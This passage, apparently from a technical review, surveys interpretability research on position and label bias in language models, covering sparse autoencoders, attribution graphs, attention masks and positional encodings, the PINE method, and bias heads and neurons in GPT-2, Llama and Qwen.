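All of these methods need a hypothesis in advance. If a researcher looks for "listed first" but the model uses an uneven weighting of quality, the search may return a misleading answer. *Sparse autoencoders* propose candidate features without labels. They rewrite each activation as a combination of many learned directions, only a few of which are active at a time:

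$$f = \text{ReLU}(W_e x + b_e), \qquad \hat{x} = W_d f + b_d$$

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Each entry $f_i$ is the strength of one feature, and the matching column $d_i$ of $W_d$ is the direction it adds. Training balances accurate reconstruction against the number and size of active features:

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \alpha \sum_i |f_i|$$

A larger $\alpha$ gives fewer active features and a less accurate reconstruction. A researcher runs the model on many résumé pairs in both orders and lists the features whose strength changes consistently across pairs. Subtracting $f_i d_i$ from the activation removes feature $i$ and leaves the rest unchanged, including anything the autoencoder failed to reconstruct. If the position term falls and the content term does not, the feature contributes to the bias.

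Researchers usually name a feature by reading texts on which it is active, so the name describes what activates the feature but not how the feature affects the answer. *Parasite Features* also distinguishes a feature's input side from its output side, and a convincing explanation needs both. The name may also be wrong about the input, since a feature that is active on first-listed résumés might respond to the start of any long document. The autoencoder could also split the position signal among several features or leave it in the reconstruction error, so failing to find a "first place" feature would not show that the model lacks one.

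Sparse autoencoders avoid one weakness of DAS because they are not trained to find features that change the answer. Some of the problem returns when a researcher tests thousands of features and reports the few with the largest effects. Measuring those features again on new pairs helps.

A *transcoder* has the same form but is trained to predict an MLP's output from its input, so its features describe what the MLP computes as well as what the activation contains. *Attribution graphs* use transcoders to trace how features affect one another during a single prompt. In the standard version, the researcher replaces the MLPs with transcoders, adds terms for their errors, and fixes the attention weights and rescaling at the values from the real run. The influence of feature $s$ on a later feature $t$ is then a simple product:

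$$A_{s \to t} = f_s \,(e_t \cdot J d_s)$$

Here $d_s$ is the direction that $s$ writes, $e_t$ is the direction that $t$ reads, and $J$ is the fixed linear map between them. The graph traces these influences from the words of the prompt to the logit difference. Because the replacement model may compute the same answer differently from the original, the graph is only a hypothesis about the original model. Researchers still have to test its main links by intervening on the original.

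For a résumé pair, the graph could help distinguish a position signal from uneven weighting. Suppose a feature for strong qualifications has a value of 4 on both résumés, and the fixed route passes on 0.6 of it from the first and 0.3 from the second. The graph would show contributions of 2.4 and 1.2, which would explain the bias without a "first position" feature. But if the attention weights cause the difference between 0.6 and 0.3, the graph cannot show why they differ, because the method takes those weights as given.

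## Order effects built into attention masks and positional encodings

A model may pass on more information from the first résumé than from the second partly because the transformer's design treats the two positions differently, whatever the résumés contain.

### How order enters the model

Language models learn by predicting the next token, and a *causal mask* stops them from looking ahead by letting each token attend only to itself and earlier tokens. In a prompt with two résumés followed by a question, tokens in the second résumé can attend to the first, but not the reverse. Tokens in the question can attend to both.

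A *positional encoding* gives the model information about distance by changing the score that an attention head computes for each pair of tokens. ALiBi, a simple encoding, subtracts $m(i-j)$ from the score when token $i$ attends to an earlier token $j$, where $m$ is a fixed slope. RoPE, which is more popular, rotates the query and key vectors by angles proportional to their positions, so the score depends on the distance between the tokens. Both tend to favour nearby tokens, and the second résumé is nearer to the question than the first.

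Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) point out in *Eliminating Position Bias of Language Models* that, apart from the attention mask and positional encoding, a transformer processes a token the same way at every position. Every order effect, including any learned in training, must therefore enter through the mask or the encoding. This makes them necessary for position bias, but it doesn't show that they determine which position the model favours.

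### Why depth favours early tokens

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers*, treat the mask as a graph with an arrow from each token to every later one. If $A^{(s)}$ is the matrix of attention weights in layer $s$, the influence of input token $j$ on token $i$ after layer $t$ is

$$P^{(t)}_{ij} = \left(A^{(t)} A^{(t-1)} \cdots A^{(0)}\right)_{ij}.$$

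The product adds up all the paths by which information can travel from $j$ to $i$. The table uses a prompt of three tokens (two options and a question), in which every token attends equally to all the tokens it can see. The left half shows where the question token's information comes from. The right half includes the residual stream, which I discuss below.

| Layers | Attention only: first option | Second option | Question | With residual stream: first option | Second option | Question |
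|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33% | 33% | 33% | 17% | 17% | 67% |
| 2 | 61% | 28% | 11% | 32% | 24% | 44% |
| 3 | 79% | 18% | 4% | 45% | 25% | 30% |

After one layer, the two options have equal influence on the question token. In the second layer, the question token attends to the second option's token again, but half of that token's content now comes from the first option. Wu and colleagues prove that without a positional encoding, and with bounded weights, the first token's share approaches 100% as the number of layers grows. In a real prompt comparing two résumés, the first token usually belongs to the instructions, so both résumés would lose their influence in the limit.

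Encodings that favour nearby tokens work against this. With ALiBi, the influence of a token $x$ places back is, up to constant factors,

$$\binom{t+x}{x}\, e^{-mx}.$$

The first factor counts paths, which increase with distance, and the second penalizes distance. Influence peaks at about $x^* = t/(e^m - 1)$. For $t = 32$ and $m = 0.1$, the peak is about 300 tokens before the question, which falls in the second résumé if each has 400 tokens and in the first if each has 200. So the formula implies that the favoured résumé can change with length alone. RoPE behaves similarly, with a weaker penalty.

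Wu and colleagues tested the theory on small attention-only networks. Each network received eight labeled items and had to output the label of the item that matched a query. During training, the matching item was equally likely to be in any position. The researchers then put identical items in two positions, varied which of them carried the correct label, and compared accuracy. Adding layers increased the advantage of early positions with every encoding they tried. ALiBi's penalty reduced that advantage more than RoPE did.

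The position bias also depended on the training data. When the answer was always first or last in training, networks with a positional encoding learned to favour both ends, while those with a causal mask but no positional encoding favoured only the beginning. Accuracy was lowest for answers in the middle only after this kind of training.

### What the residual stream changes

Large trained models do not collapse onto the first token. Herasimchyk, Labryga and colleagues (2026), in *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers*, attribute this to the residual stream, which preserves each token's own content. They replace the attention matrix in each layer with a mixture,

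$$R^{(t)} = (1-\lambda_t)\, I + \lambda_t A^{(t)},$$

where $I$ leaves every token as it was and $\lambda_t$ is the relative strength of attention. The right half of the table uses $\lambda_t = 0.5$. After three layers, the first option has 1.8 times the influence of the second, compared with 4.5 times for attention alone.

Herasimchyk and colleagues estimated $\lambda_t$ for each layer of ten models with 3 to 176 billion parameters, and predicted how much each input token should affect the next word. They compared this with the measured effect of small changes to each token, across 30 combinations of model and text. On average, influence would have to move by 9% of the prompt's length to turn the predicted profile into the measured one, compared with 62% for the attention-only theory. Many of the profiles were U-shaped, with the most influence at the beginning and end of the prompt. Their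 theory also correctly predicted the direction of change in all 24 tests where they made attention stronger or weaker.

The predictions for ALiBi models use no information about the content of the text, so they are good evidence of an order bias in the architecture. The predictions for RoPE models had to use average attention patterns from the trained model, which may include biases learned in training.

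*Lost in the Middle at Birth* (Chowdhury, 2026) derives a U-shape even for models with no training and no positional encoding. Other networks became U-shaped only after biased training, but the two results do not necessarily conflict, because those experiments measured correct answers and Chowdhury's theory concerns influence. Herasimchyk and colleagues leave the link between influence and correct answers to future work. In Chowdhury's theory, the late peak is at the final token alone. In a hiring prompt that token belongs to the question, so the peak would not help the second résumé.

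### Making the options symmetric

PINE, a method Wang and colleagues introduced in 2024, removes both asymmetries without retraining the model. It lets the options attend to each other in both directions, but each token still attends only to earlier tokens within its own option, which preserves the word order inside each résumé. PINE then assigns new position numbers. When a token in one option attends to the others, PINE places that token's own option last and orders the others by how much attention they would get without a positional encoding, with the one that would get the most placed nearest. It orders the options in the same way for tokens in the question.

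None of these steps uses the original order, so the output is the same in both orders and $p$ is exactly zero. The proof does not cover labels, such as the names "Assistant A" and "Assistant B" that the judge prompts in these experiments give the answers. A preference for the letter A could remain if each name stays with its answer when the order changes.

The table shows the percentage of correct verdicts when models compared two answers to reasoning problems. I added the average of the two fixed orders.

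| Model | Correct answer first | Correct answer second | Average of the two | Random order | PINE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 80.3 | 66.0 | 73.2 | 65.3 | 73.4 |
| Llama 3 70B | 87.8 | 80.3 | 84.1 | 78.9 | 87.6 |
| Qwen 1.5 72B | 83.0 | 68.7 | 75.9 | 68.2 | 69.0 |
| Qwen 1.5 110B | 90.0 | 73.0 | 81.5 | 78.0 | 86.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 93.7 | 76.0 | 84.9 | 85.5 | 91.3 |

Wang and colleagues report that PINE improves accuracy by 8 to 10 percentage points over random order in most cases. But a random mixture of two orders should score close to their average, and for three of these models it scored lower than either order alone. Compared with the average, PINE gained almost nothing on Llama 3 8B, gained between 3 and 7 points on three of the others, and lost 7 points on Qwen 1.5 72B. The improvement in accuracy is therefore less certain than the removal of the order effect.

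PINE took about twice as long as normal with two options and eight times as long with twenty documents. Some models also began to answer the user's question instead of comparing the two answers, which suggests that changing the attention affects more than how models handle position.

A cruder change in the same experiments kept RoPE and the original order but stopped the second answer from attending to the first. This reversed the bias in Llama 3 8B, where accuracy was now 43.7% when the correct answer came first and 66.7% when it came second, as one would expect if the mask favours the first answer and RoPE favours the nearer one. But in Qwen 1.5 7B, it widened the first answer's advantage from 8 to 17 percentage points. Both models have a causal mask, so the mask alone doesn't determine the direction of the bias.

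### Scaling one channel of the residual stream

The mask also leaves positional information in the hidden states that later layers can use. Yu, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigate Position Bias in LLMs via Scaling a Single Hidden States Channel*, gave Mistral 7B a list of 50 key-value pairs and asked for the value of one key. They blocked the tokens of the correct pair from attending to anything before that pair, but only in layers 2 to 8. Layers 15 to 20, which retrieve the value, then attended more to the pair, wherever it was in the list. The researchers had not changed the mask or the positional encoding in those later layers, so the information must have reached them through the residual stream.

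They then looked for this information in single *channels*, the numbers that make up the residual stream's vector. After averaging over 2,000 random strings, they found channels whose values rose or fell steadily with position. Lowering channel 213 of Mistral for one pair greatly increased attention to that pair.

Their remedy multiplies one such channel by a factor between 0.5 and −1, only in the middle layers and only for the last token's attention to the other tokens. A factor above 1 moved attention towards the beginning of the prompt, and a negative factor moved it towards the end. The effect on accuracy varied widely in a harder version of the task with 140 pairs.

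| Model | Average accuracy before | After scaling |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 1.1 7B | 82.3% | 97.5% |
| MPT 30B | 50.7% | 65.9% |
| Mistral 7B | 94.2% | 94.2% |
| Llama 2 13B | 71.0% | 53.9% |

These figures probably overstate how well the method works, because Yu and colleagues chose the channel using 100 examples of the same kind of task. Scaling the channel barely changed scores on a general knowledge test in the three models they checked. None of the tasks involved a preference between options, so it is unknown whether the channel affects $p$.

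Both interventions date from 2024, and Yu and colleagues note that newer models such as Qwen 2.5 already do almost perfectly on retrieval tests like theirs. Later work has not settled on a standard remedy. *On the Runway Cascade of Transformers for Language Modeling* (2026) still describes finding practical solutions to the mask's effects as an open problem. Chu, Wang and colleagues reduce order sensitivity through training instead in *Towards Order Fairness*.

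### What a fixed tilt leaves unexplained

Yin and colleagues distinguish the bias they study, towards places in a list of options, from a bias towards positions in the input regardless of content. The architectural theories concern the second bias. If the mask and the encoding only added a constant to the log-odds of the first option, $p$ would be the same for good and poor options, so it could not change sign as quality falls.

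Some recent results are compatible with a constant $p$. In *When Specifications Conflict* (2026), models followed one of two contradictory specifications, and they clearly preferred the second only in the one comparison where they had little preference between the formats. A constant $p$ of −0.3 would produce this pattern, because a model would choose the second option 57% of the time when $c = 0$ but only 51% of the time when $|c| = 3$. Other results are harder to reconcile with a constant. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) gave 30 models a choice between short-term and long-term rewards and found that order bias depended on the time horizon in the prompt. For Claude models, the bias peaked at 20 to 50 years. Changing the horizon hardly changes the options' positions in the prompt, so the architecture alone should not produce such a peak.

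A fixed tilt can produce the switch if it multiplies the options' values instead of adding to the score. With the uneven weights $w_1$ and $w_2$ described earlier, $p$ changes sign when both options fall below the implicit standard. The architecture could produce the uneven weights, but the standard differs between models and tasks and would have to be learned in training.

This idea might also explain the centrality bias. Suppose influence over a list of three is U-shaped, with weights of 1, 0.5 and 0.8. Three good options worth 1 each score 1, 0.5 and 0.8, so the first wins. Three poor options worth −1 each score −1, −0.5 and −0.8, so the middle one wins because its faults count least. This fits GPT-4o-mini, whose choices among three résumés switched from the first to the middle at the same quality level where its bias in pairs switched. Llama 3 8B fits only partly: at temperature 0 it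 chose the first and last of the second-level colours equally often and never the middle one, but it did not favour the middle among poor options. This explanation is speculative, and a U-shape over a whole prompt does not guarantee one over a short list within it.

### An experiment that could decide

Applying PINE to the résumé or colour pairs would not show whether the bias comes from the architecture or from a learned habit, because PINE forces $p$ to zero whatever the cause. It would still be useful for checking whether $c$ remains.

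A partial removal would be more informative. One run could keep the mask but give both colours the same position numbers relative to the question. Another could keep the positional encoding but block attention from the second colour to the first in the early layers, as in the Mistral experiment. Both runs would need to cover all four quality levels and both orders. Llama 3 8B is a suitable model because its weights are public and its choices among colours show the switch. If the colours in each pair are equally good, those choices imply a $p$ of about 0.9 at the best level and −1.7 at the worst.

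If one of these changes removes a constant tilt of 0.5, $p$ falls to about 0.4 for the best colours and −2.2 for the worst, and the switch remains. If the change instead halves the difference between the weights, $p$ shrinks to about 0.5 and −0.8. The results for the best colours would be almost identical, so only the results for the worst can distinguish the two explanations. If $p$ barely changes in either run, the model probably uses a learned rule about list position and can recover the order from whichever source remains.

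Inserting neutral text between the two options would test the distinction Yin and colleagues draw. The added text moves the first option further from the question without changing its place in the list, so a large change in $p$ would indicate a bias towards input positions. This test needs only the model's logits.

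## Attention heads and neurons behind positional bias

The mask, the positional encoding and any rule about order that the model learned in training can affect an answer only through the model's attention heads and neurons. Several teams have tried to identify which ones are responsible for positional bias. Most of them used multiple-choice questions, which cause two difficulties. First, a model that favours "A" may favour either the letter or the first position. Second, the components that carry a bias towards a letter may be the ones that normally carry the correct answer.

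### How a model answers with a letter

*Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?* (2023) traced correct answers in Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter language model. At the last token of the prompt, *correct letter heads* attend to the letter of the right option and raise its score. Other heads, the *content gatherers*, attend to the last words of the right option's text and influence where the correct letter heads attend. *Answer, Assemble, Ace* (Wiegreffe, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024) reports that the correct letter heads promote a letter based on its place in the order of symbols, though this holds only partly for symbols other than A to D. So a model may first select a position, such as "second option", and then retrieve the letter there. Patching can miss a position effect in a two-stage process like this, as described earlier.

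Wiegreffe and colleagues studied the open models Olmo 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 1.5B. They wrote each question in four versions, with the correct answer in a different place each time, and patched the last token's activations from one version into another. In Olmo, patching layer 24 of 32 was enough to switch the answer from one letter to the other. Later layers mostly raised the score of the letter the model had already selected, and a few attention heads produced most of that increase.

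When the options had unusual labels such as Q, Z, R and X, Olmo and Qwen sometimes gave high scores to A, B, C and D in earlier layers and switched to the labels in the prompt only in a late layer. No option had the label A, so this early preference must be for the letters themselves.

The patching experiments used only questions that the model answered correctly in both versions. Moving the right answer while keeping the letters fixed cancels the position term. The results therefore map how the model normally selects a letter, which is a useful baseline for studies of bias. A supposed bias head on this route may only be performing its normal function.

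### The letter A in GPT-2

Li and Gao (2024), in *Anchored Answers*, tested all four sizes of OpenAI's 2019 GPT-2 models for positional bias. They used five sets of questions with two to five options and kept only the questions whose correct answer was not A. The table shows how often each model still answered "A".

| Questions | Options | Small | Medium | Large | XL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recalling the right name | 2 | 45.5% | 97.4% | 100.0% | 85.8% |
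| Logical deduction | 3 | 63.0% | 94.0% | 100.0% | 17.0% |
| Picking a later year | 4 | 32.1% | 95.0% | 99.5% | 98.0% |
| Science exam | 4 | 54.6% | 91.6% | 97.6% | 69.9% |
| Common sense | 5 | 34.8% | 81.5% | 99.6% | 97.7% |

The bias varies irregularly with model size. GPT-2 Large almost always answers "A", while GPT-2 Small's rate of 45.5% on two-option questions is no higher than guessing would give. The bias also persisted when the questions consisted of random characters or random words, especially in the two largest models, so it does not depend on the model understanding the question.

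To find the source of the bias toward "A", Li and Gao applied the logit lens to each MLP's output at the last token and compared the score for "A" with the score for the correct letter. The layers that favoured "A" most were late ones, such as layer 9 of 12 in GPT-2 Small and layer 34 of 36 in GPT-2 Large. The last one or two layers favoured the correct letter, but not by enough to change the answer. Within the layers they had identified, they took the ten neurons with the largest contributions and kept those that favoured "A" over the correct letter by more than 4 logits.

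One neuron in GPT-2 Large met this test 100% of the time across the five datasets. The fixed vector that it adds to the residual stream, its *value vector*, mostly promotes tokens such as "A", "An" and "Aires". The corresponding neuron in GPT-2 Medium promotes "a", "an", "another" and "something", and one in GPT-2 Small promotes common first words of a sentence, including "A", "The" and "This". These neurons seem to handle ordinary English grammar, so part of GPT-2's bias may be that "A" is a likely word after "Answer:".

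Li and Gao then edited the value vectors:

$$v' = v - u_A + 8\,u_{\text{correct}}$$

Here $u_A$ and $u_{\text{correct}}$ are the vectors with which the model computes the logits of "A" and of the correct letter. The test items were ones the model had wrongly answered with "A", so accuracy started at zero. The edit raised it to 100% on all five datasets for one neuron in GPT-2 Small and to between 96.7% and 100% for the neuron in GPT-2 Large.

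These figures are much less impressive than they look, because the edit appears to give the model the answer. As printed, the formula adds the vector of whichever letter is correct, with a weight of eight. Without the edit, each model averaged only 23% to 47% accuracy with one or two worked examples in the prompt, so GPT-2 Small is very unlikely to know the answers to all the science questions. Subtracting $u_A$ alone would be a fairer test of whether the neuron causes the bias.

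Some attention heads at the last token also attended more to "A" than to the correct letter. Swapping a head's attention between the two letters, which again requires knowing the answer, corrected over 90% of the name questions in GPT-2 Medium but at most 28% of the items in its other datasets. Li and Gao conclude that the MLPs matter more than the heads, but the comparison is uneven because the swap has no equivalent of the eightfold push towards the right answer.

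### Letter or first place

Li and Gao call the effect positional, while Wiegreffe and colleagues describe it as label bias. The behaviour fits both descriptions because A always came first. The value vectors suggest label bias, since a vector that promotes the token "A" would do so wherever the A option stood. But the prompt affects how much of that vector the neuron adds, and the neuron could be more active when A comes first. The attention heads also fit both descriptions. The four-prompt test described earlier would distinguish positional bias from label bias.

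In *UniBias*, Zhou, Feng and colleagues (2024) report both kinds of bias in Llama 2 7B. They added up the scores that the neurons' value vectors give to each letter, without any prompt, and "A" had the highest total. They also found an attention head that favoured the first option on science questions whatever the correct answer was, even when they changed the order of the options. The head responds to position if the letters moved with the options, but if the letters stayed fixed, it could be responding to "A". The first option is usually labelled A, so in an ordinary prompt the neurons and the head both push the model towards the same answer.

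They found a similar difference between two heads in layer 16 when the prompt contained two worked examples, one positive and one negative film review. Head 29 attended more to whichever example came last, even after they reversed the order. Head 19 attended about equally to both positions on average, but gave more weight to the example whose label matched the new review. Classifying the reviews by this head's attention alone would have been correct for 35 of 40. Heads that receive the same input can therefore differ sharply in their sensitivity to order.

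Their method selects components that affect the labels strongly, favour some labels over others and barely change from one question to the next, then sets them to zero. The researchers choose the cut-offs that make the labels' average scores most even on 20 examples per label. As printed, the formula for how much a component favours some labels always equals zero, so the software presumably uses something else, such as absolute differences.

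Across twelve datasets, average accuracy rose from 67.1% to 70.5% in Llama 2 7B and from 72.5% to 75.5% in Llama 2 13B. The gains on multiple-choice questions were smaller.

| Multiple-choice questions | Unmodified | Neurons removed | Heads removed | Both removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Science exam, Llama 2 7B | 51.9% | 51.9% | 53.0% | 53.1% |
| General knowledge, Llama 2 7B | 41.7% | 42.6% | 44.7% | 44.8% |

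Nearly all of this improvement came from removing heads, the opposite of what Li and Gao concluded for GPT-2. In the 13-billion-parameter model, accuracy on the same two tests rose by less than 0.3 points. Accuracy is also an indirect measure of bias, because a model can become more accurate while its position term stays the same.

The method looks for components that barely change across questions, which is a more serious limit for studying preference distortion. It would miss a head responsible for the switch between good and poor résumés, because that head would vary strongly from pair to pair.

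Larger and newer models may not share the pull towards A. *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next*, the study of legal questions, also gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 the options without the question. The model picked the last option 45.0% of the time and the first only 7.7%. Its accuracy without the question was 12.2% when the correct answer came first and 65.0% when it came last. A neuron that always promotes "A" can't explain this preference for the last option.

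### Changing the option symbols

Yang, Jian and Li (2025), in *Option Symbol Matters*, studied why a model's accuracy changes when the same options have different symbols. Mistral 7B answered 80.4% of a set of school reading questions correctly when the options were labelled with the letters A to D, but only 54.5% with the Roman numerals i to iv. The gap varied widely across the five models they tested, and Llama 3 8B lost only 1.6 points on general knowledge.

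Yang, Jian and Li traced the effect of option symbols in Llama 2 7B by path patching between prompts that differed only in those symbols. A few heads, mostly in layers 15 to 25, each accounted for more than 4% of the change. The two with the largest effects, head 31 in layer 18 and head 29 in layer 24, attended almost exclusively to the four symbols, and head 31 gave most weight to the symbol the model chose. Heads with smaller effects spread their attention over the text of the question and options. The researchers suggest that the model relies too much on the symbols because its training rewards it for predicting the next token.

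An unbiased head could produce the same result. Changing A–D to 1–4 changes the correct token from, say, "B" to "2", so patching any head that copies the chosen symbol into the answer will reduce the score for "B". The two leading heads closely resemble Chinchilla's correct letter heads, which are part of how the model normally answers. It's also risky to infer what a head does from where it attends. *How LLMs Are Persuaded* (2026) patched heads in models answering multiple-choice questions and found that influential heads also attended to instructions and formatting.

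Setting the top 32 heads to zero gives better evidence that they contribute to the problem. Accuracy on general knowledge questions with Roman numeral labels rose from 25.5%, about chance for four options, to 32.5%. With the labels A to D, it fell only slightly, from 36.5% to 34.5%.

The repair that Yang, Jian and Li propose keeps the heads but changes their output. They average each head's output over 1,000 questions with different symbols, on the assumption that the parts specific to each answer cancel and leave only the bias. They then push the output away from this average:

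$$v' = v + \alpha\, e\,(v - \bar v)$$

Here $v$ is the head's output, $\bar v$ is its average, $e$ is larger for heads with larger causal effects, and $\alpha$ sets the overall strength. The gap between the best and the worst symbol set shrank from 13.6 to 3.7 percentage points on general knowledge, from 23.5 to 11.9 on the easier reading questions, and from 14.0 to 10.2 on the harder ones. Accuracy with A to D rose by 1.2 to 2.1 points, and most of the narrowing came from the Roman numerals.

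Each head's average probably contains more than bias, since it includes anything the head does on every question, such as signalling that the answer should be a symbol. Pushing a head away from its average makes it respond more strongly to the current question, which could raise accuracy for reasons unrelated to the symbols. Yang, Jian and Li tested this repair in detail only on Llama 2 7B, with averages taken from the same benchmarks used for testing. Because the prompts differ only in their symbols, these heads are not evidence about positional bias.

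### Choosing between stocks

In *Tracing Positional Bias in Financial Decision-Making*, Dimino, Saxena and colleagues (2025) asked three sizes of Qwen2.5, Alibaba's open model family, which of two companies was the better investment. The models answered with a ticker symbol, such as MSFT, rather than a letter. The 18 companies gave 306 ordered pairs. Combining these with ten criteria, two wordings of the question and four descriptions of the adviser produced 24,480 prompts. Each was run three times, giving 73,440 observations.

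The table shows the typical rise in a company's probability, in percentage points, when it moves from second to first place. A negative number means second place has the advantage. The prompts name the companies before the criterion. The last column shows results for the largest model when it is told that it is a conservative investment adviser.

| Criterion | 1.5B | 7B | 14B | 14B, conservative |
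|---|---|---|---|---|
| Financial fundamentals | 81.4 | 82.7 | 7.9 | 0.3 |
| Environmental and social record | 76.5 | 49.3 | −2.0 | −1.3 |
| Growth | 74.6 | 36.5 | 0.0 | −48.8 |
| Dividends | 68.1 | 59.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Innovation | 64.9 | 23.1 | 0.0 | 0.1 |
| Risk | 62.1 | 31.9 | 28.1 | 0.0 |

The bias towards the first company is very strong in the smallest model and mostly disappears in the largest. Dimino and colleagues treat risk as the exception, and suggest that words such as "volatility" cause a bias that larger models don't overcome. But the 28.1-point bias depends heavily on the prompt. It fell to 6.3 points when the criterion came before the companies, to 3.7 with an aggressive adviser and to zero with a conservative one.

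They also report that the conservative description amplifies the bias in most categories, perhaps by strengthening primacy. This conclusion relies on a statistic that measures how consistently the shifts point in one direction, not how large they are. Under the conservative description, only one of the ten criteria, growth, shifts by more than 2 points, and there the model favours the *second* company.

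Part of the decline with model size may come from stronger preferences ($c$) rather than a weaker position term ($p$). With $p = 1$, moving a company to first place raises its probability by 46 points if $c = 0$ but only 4 points if $c = 4$. The 14B model may have stronger preferences about well-known companies. Since Dimino and colleagues had the logits, they could have checked this by reporting the shift in log-odds.

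### The heads in Qwen2.5 and a mismatch

Dimino and colleagues located the bias by using the logit lens to convert the residual stream at every layer and token into scores for the two tickers. The scores differed most in layers 12 to 24 of the two smaller models and 32 to 48 of the 14B model, mostly at tokens in the second half of the prompt. The results for tokens inside the prompt are hard to interpret because the logit lens shows the model's prediction for the next word of the question there, which may not be the company it will recommend.

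They then set each attention head to zero in turn and measured the change in the log-odds of the first company over the second. They list five "universal" bias heads for the 1.5B model, five for the 7B model and thirteen for the 14B model. Most are in the middle or later layers, such as layers 16 to 22 of 28 in the 1.5B model, though one in the 7B model is in the first layer.

Dimino and colleagues selected the strongest tenth of the heads for each of the two wordings. The selections overlapped by 39.5% in the 1.5B model, 45.7% in the 7B model and 41.8% in the 14B model. This is more than the roughly 10% expected by chance, but more than half of the selected heads still differ between wordings. Some of the overlap may come from heads that matter for any answer.

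The change from a single ablation combines the content and position terms. If Dimino and colleagues averaged the signed changes over both orders, the content term would cancel. If they ranked heads by the size of the change, a head that identifies the better company would also rank high. The most useful next step would be to remove the listed heads together and check whether the order effect falls while the content term stays the same. They did not report this test, and they leave activation patching to future work.

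Their behavioural and internal results conflict for the 7B model. Being listed first adds 23 to 83 points to a company's probability in the model's answers. But they interpret the logit lens at the last token as showing that the 1.5B model favours the first company, while the 7B and 14B models slightly favour the second.

The most obvious explanation for the mismatch between the 7B model's readout and its answers is an error in a definition. The paper ranks all tokens from the highest logit to the lowest and subtracts the second company's rank from the first company's. A negative result means the first company is closer to the top, but the paper describes it as a win for the second. Correcting this makes the 7B model's readout agree with its answers. However, it also reverses the 1.5B model's readout, which would then favour the second company, even though that model's answers favour the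 first more strongly than the 7B model's do.

One reversed sign therefore can't explain the results for both models. A hidden mechanism can't explain them either, because at the final layer the logit lens gives the model's actual scores. The remaining possibilities include a difference in the prompts behind the two analyses, a problem with multi-token tickers, or a plotting error. The results section also swaps the descriptions of the two wordings at one point. Until someone resolves this, the direction of the internal bias in this study is unreliable. The finding that the two companies' scores separate in the later layers is less affected because it doesn't depend on the sign.

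### Letter preferences passed between models

*Subliminal Transfer of Positional Biases in Language Models* (2026) tests whether a model can inherit a preference for an answer letter from another model. In *subliminal learning*, a teacher model generates training data for a student model, and the student acquires one of the teacher's preferences although nothing in the data refers to it. The preference transferred in seven of the eight models tested. The shift towards the target letter ranged from less than 0.2 percentage points, which would hardly matter in practice, to about 10.

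In Qwen2.5 7B, leaving out the *divergence tokens* cut the shift by a factor of four, to within noise. These tokens are the points in the data where teachers with different preferences would have continued differently. The geometry of the model's letter representations, in particular how closely tokens are tied to one another, predicted which letters transferred most strongly. The model's preference lay along a direction in the residual stream at late layers, and steering along that direction changed the letter it chose.

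The other models did not all work the same way, and the study sorts the eight into five patterns. Phi-3-medium, a Microsoft model, had a clear direction for the letter and responded to steering along it, but its ordinary choices did not shift. A search inside a model can therefore find a "bias direction" even when the model's behaviour is not biased. Despite the paper's title, the experiment concerns letters, so it is direct evidence about label bias but only indirect evidence about positional bias.

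Steering can also change where a model puts the correct answer when it writes its own multiple-choice questions. *Do Large Language Models Plan Answer Positions?* (2026) took 200 questions for which Llama 3.2 3B had made A the correct option and steered the model towards B. Steering worked better at the next-to-last token than at the last. As with the letter preference in Qwen2.5, the signal could represent the letter, the position or both. A model may also use a different signal when it chooses between options than when it places an answer.

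### Judges and missing controls

Models that compare two answers show some of the strongest order effects, but most research on these models measures only their verdicts. *BayesJudge* estimated a separate position term for each of three models that judged text summaries. All three leaned towards the second summary, with estimates of −2.35 for Claude Haiku 4.5, −0.57 for GPT-4o-mini and −0.11 for DeepSeek V4 Flash. Such differences between judges would be a good target for research on the internals of open models.

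In *Inside the Unfair Judge*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) examined the internals of three open judges and found directions for seven irrelevant cues, such as answer length. Steering along these directions could reproduce biased scores or remove them. But the judges scored one answer at a time, so order was not among the cues. Xu and colleagues also don't claim that unsteered judges produce biased scores only through these directions. Liu and colleagues patched a model that compared two documents, but their design can't locate a constant bias towards the first document.

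Work on social bias shows that a list of heads can easily mislead. Alam (2026), in *What Does a Bias Head Measure?*, repeated a published method for finding "bias heads" in Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, then silenced the heads it selected. None of the sets tested reduced the rate of unfair answers. One seemed to lower it by 12.7 percentage points, but 31% of the model's output had become impossible to classify. The method's description could also be read in two ways, and the two readings had only 2 of 10 selected heads in common.

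Two of Alam's checks would improve the studies of positional bias. He compared each selected set with ten random sets from the same layers, because silencing a random set can also change the answers, and a single random set gives little indication of how large such changes usually are. He also ran the same questions under four prompts and found that the choice of prompt explained 64% of the variation in the heads' scores. A similar sensitivity to the prompt could explain the limited overlap between the two wordings in the stock experiment.

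The positional studies agree most on depth, since most of the components they identify are in the middle or later layers. This agreement is weaker evidence for a shared bias mechanism than it seems, because models also select correct answers in those layers, and the logit lens is most sensitive to components near the output.

| Question | What agrees | What does not |
|---|---|---|
| Where are the components? | Mostly in middle or later layers in GPT-2, Llama 2 and Qwen2.5 | One listed head in Qwen2.5 7B is in the first layer |
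| Heads or neurons? | Both seem to contribute in GPT-2 and Llama 2 | Li and Gao emphasise neurons in GPT-2; for Zhou and colleagues, heads gave most of the gain on multiple-choice questions |
| Letter or place? | GPT-2, Llama 2 and Qwen2.5 all contain components or directions that favour particular letters | GPT-2's bias could be either; the stock choices involve place alone |
| Which option gains? | A or the first option in GPT-2, Llama 2 and the smaller Qwen2.5 models | The second company in one setting of Qwen2.5 14B; the last option in Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
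| Are the components the same across prompts? | One neuron in GPT-2 Large recurs in all five datasets | Dimino and colleagues found 39.5% to 45.7% overlap between two wordings |
| Does changing the components remove the bias? | Interventions raised accuracy in GPT-2 and Llama 2 | The GPT-2 edit appears to supply the answer, and no study reports $p$ and $c$ separately after its intervention |

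## Internal sources of gender, race, name and source bias

Identity cues are easier to isolate than position. Replacing "Daniel" with "Emily" may change only one token, so a researcher can patch between the two prompts token by token. Many hiring studies also show the model one applicant at a time, which removes the position term and leaves the effect of the name, $n$.

### Early results from GPT-2

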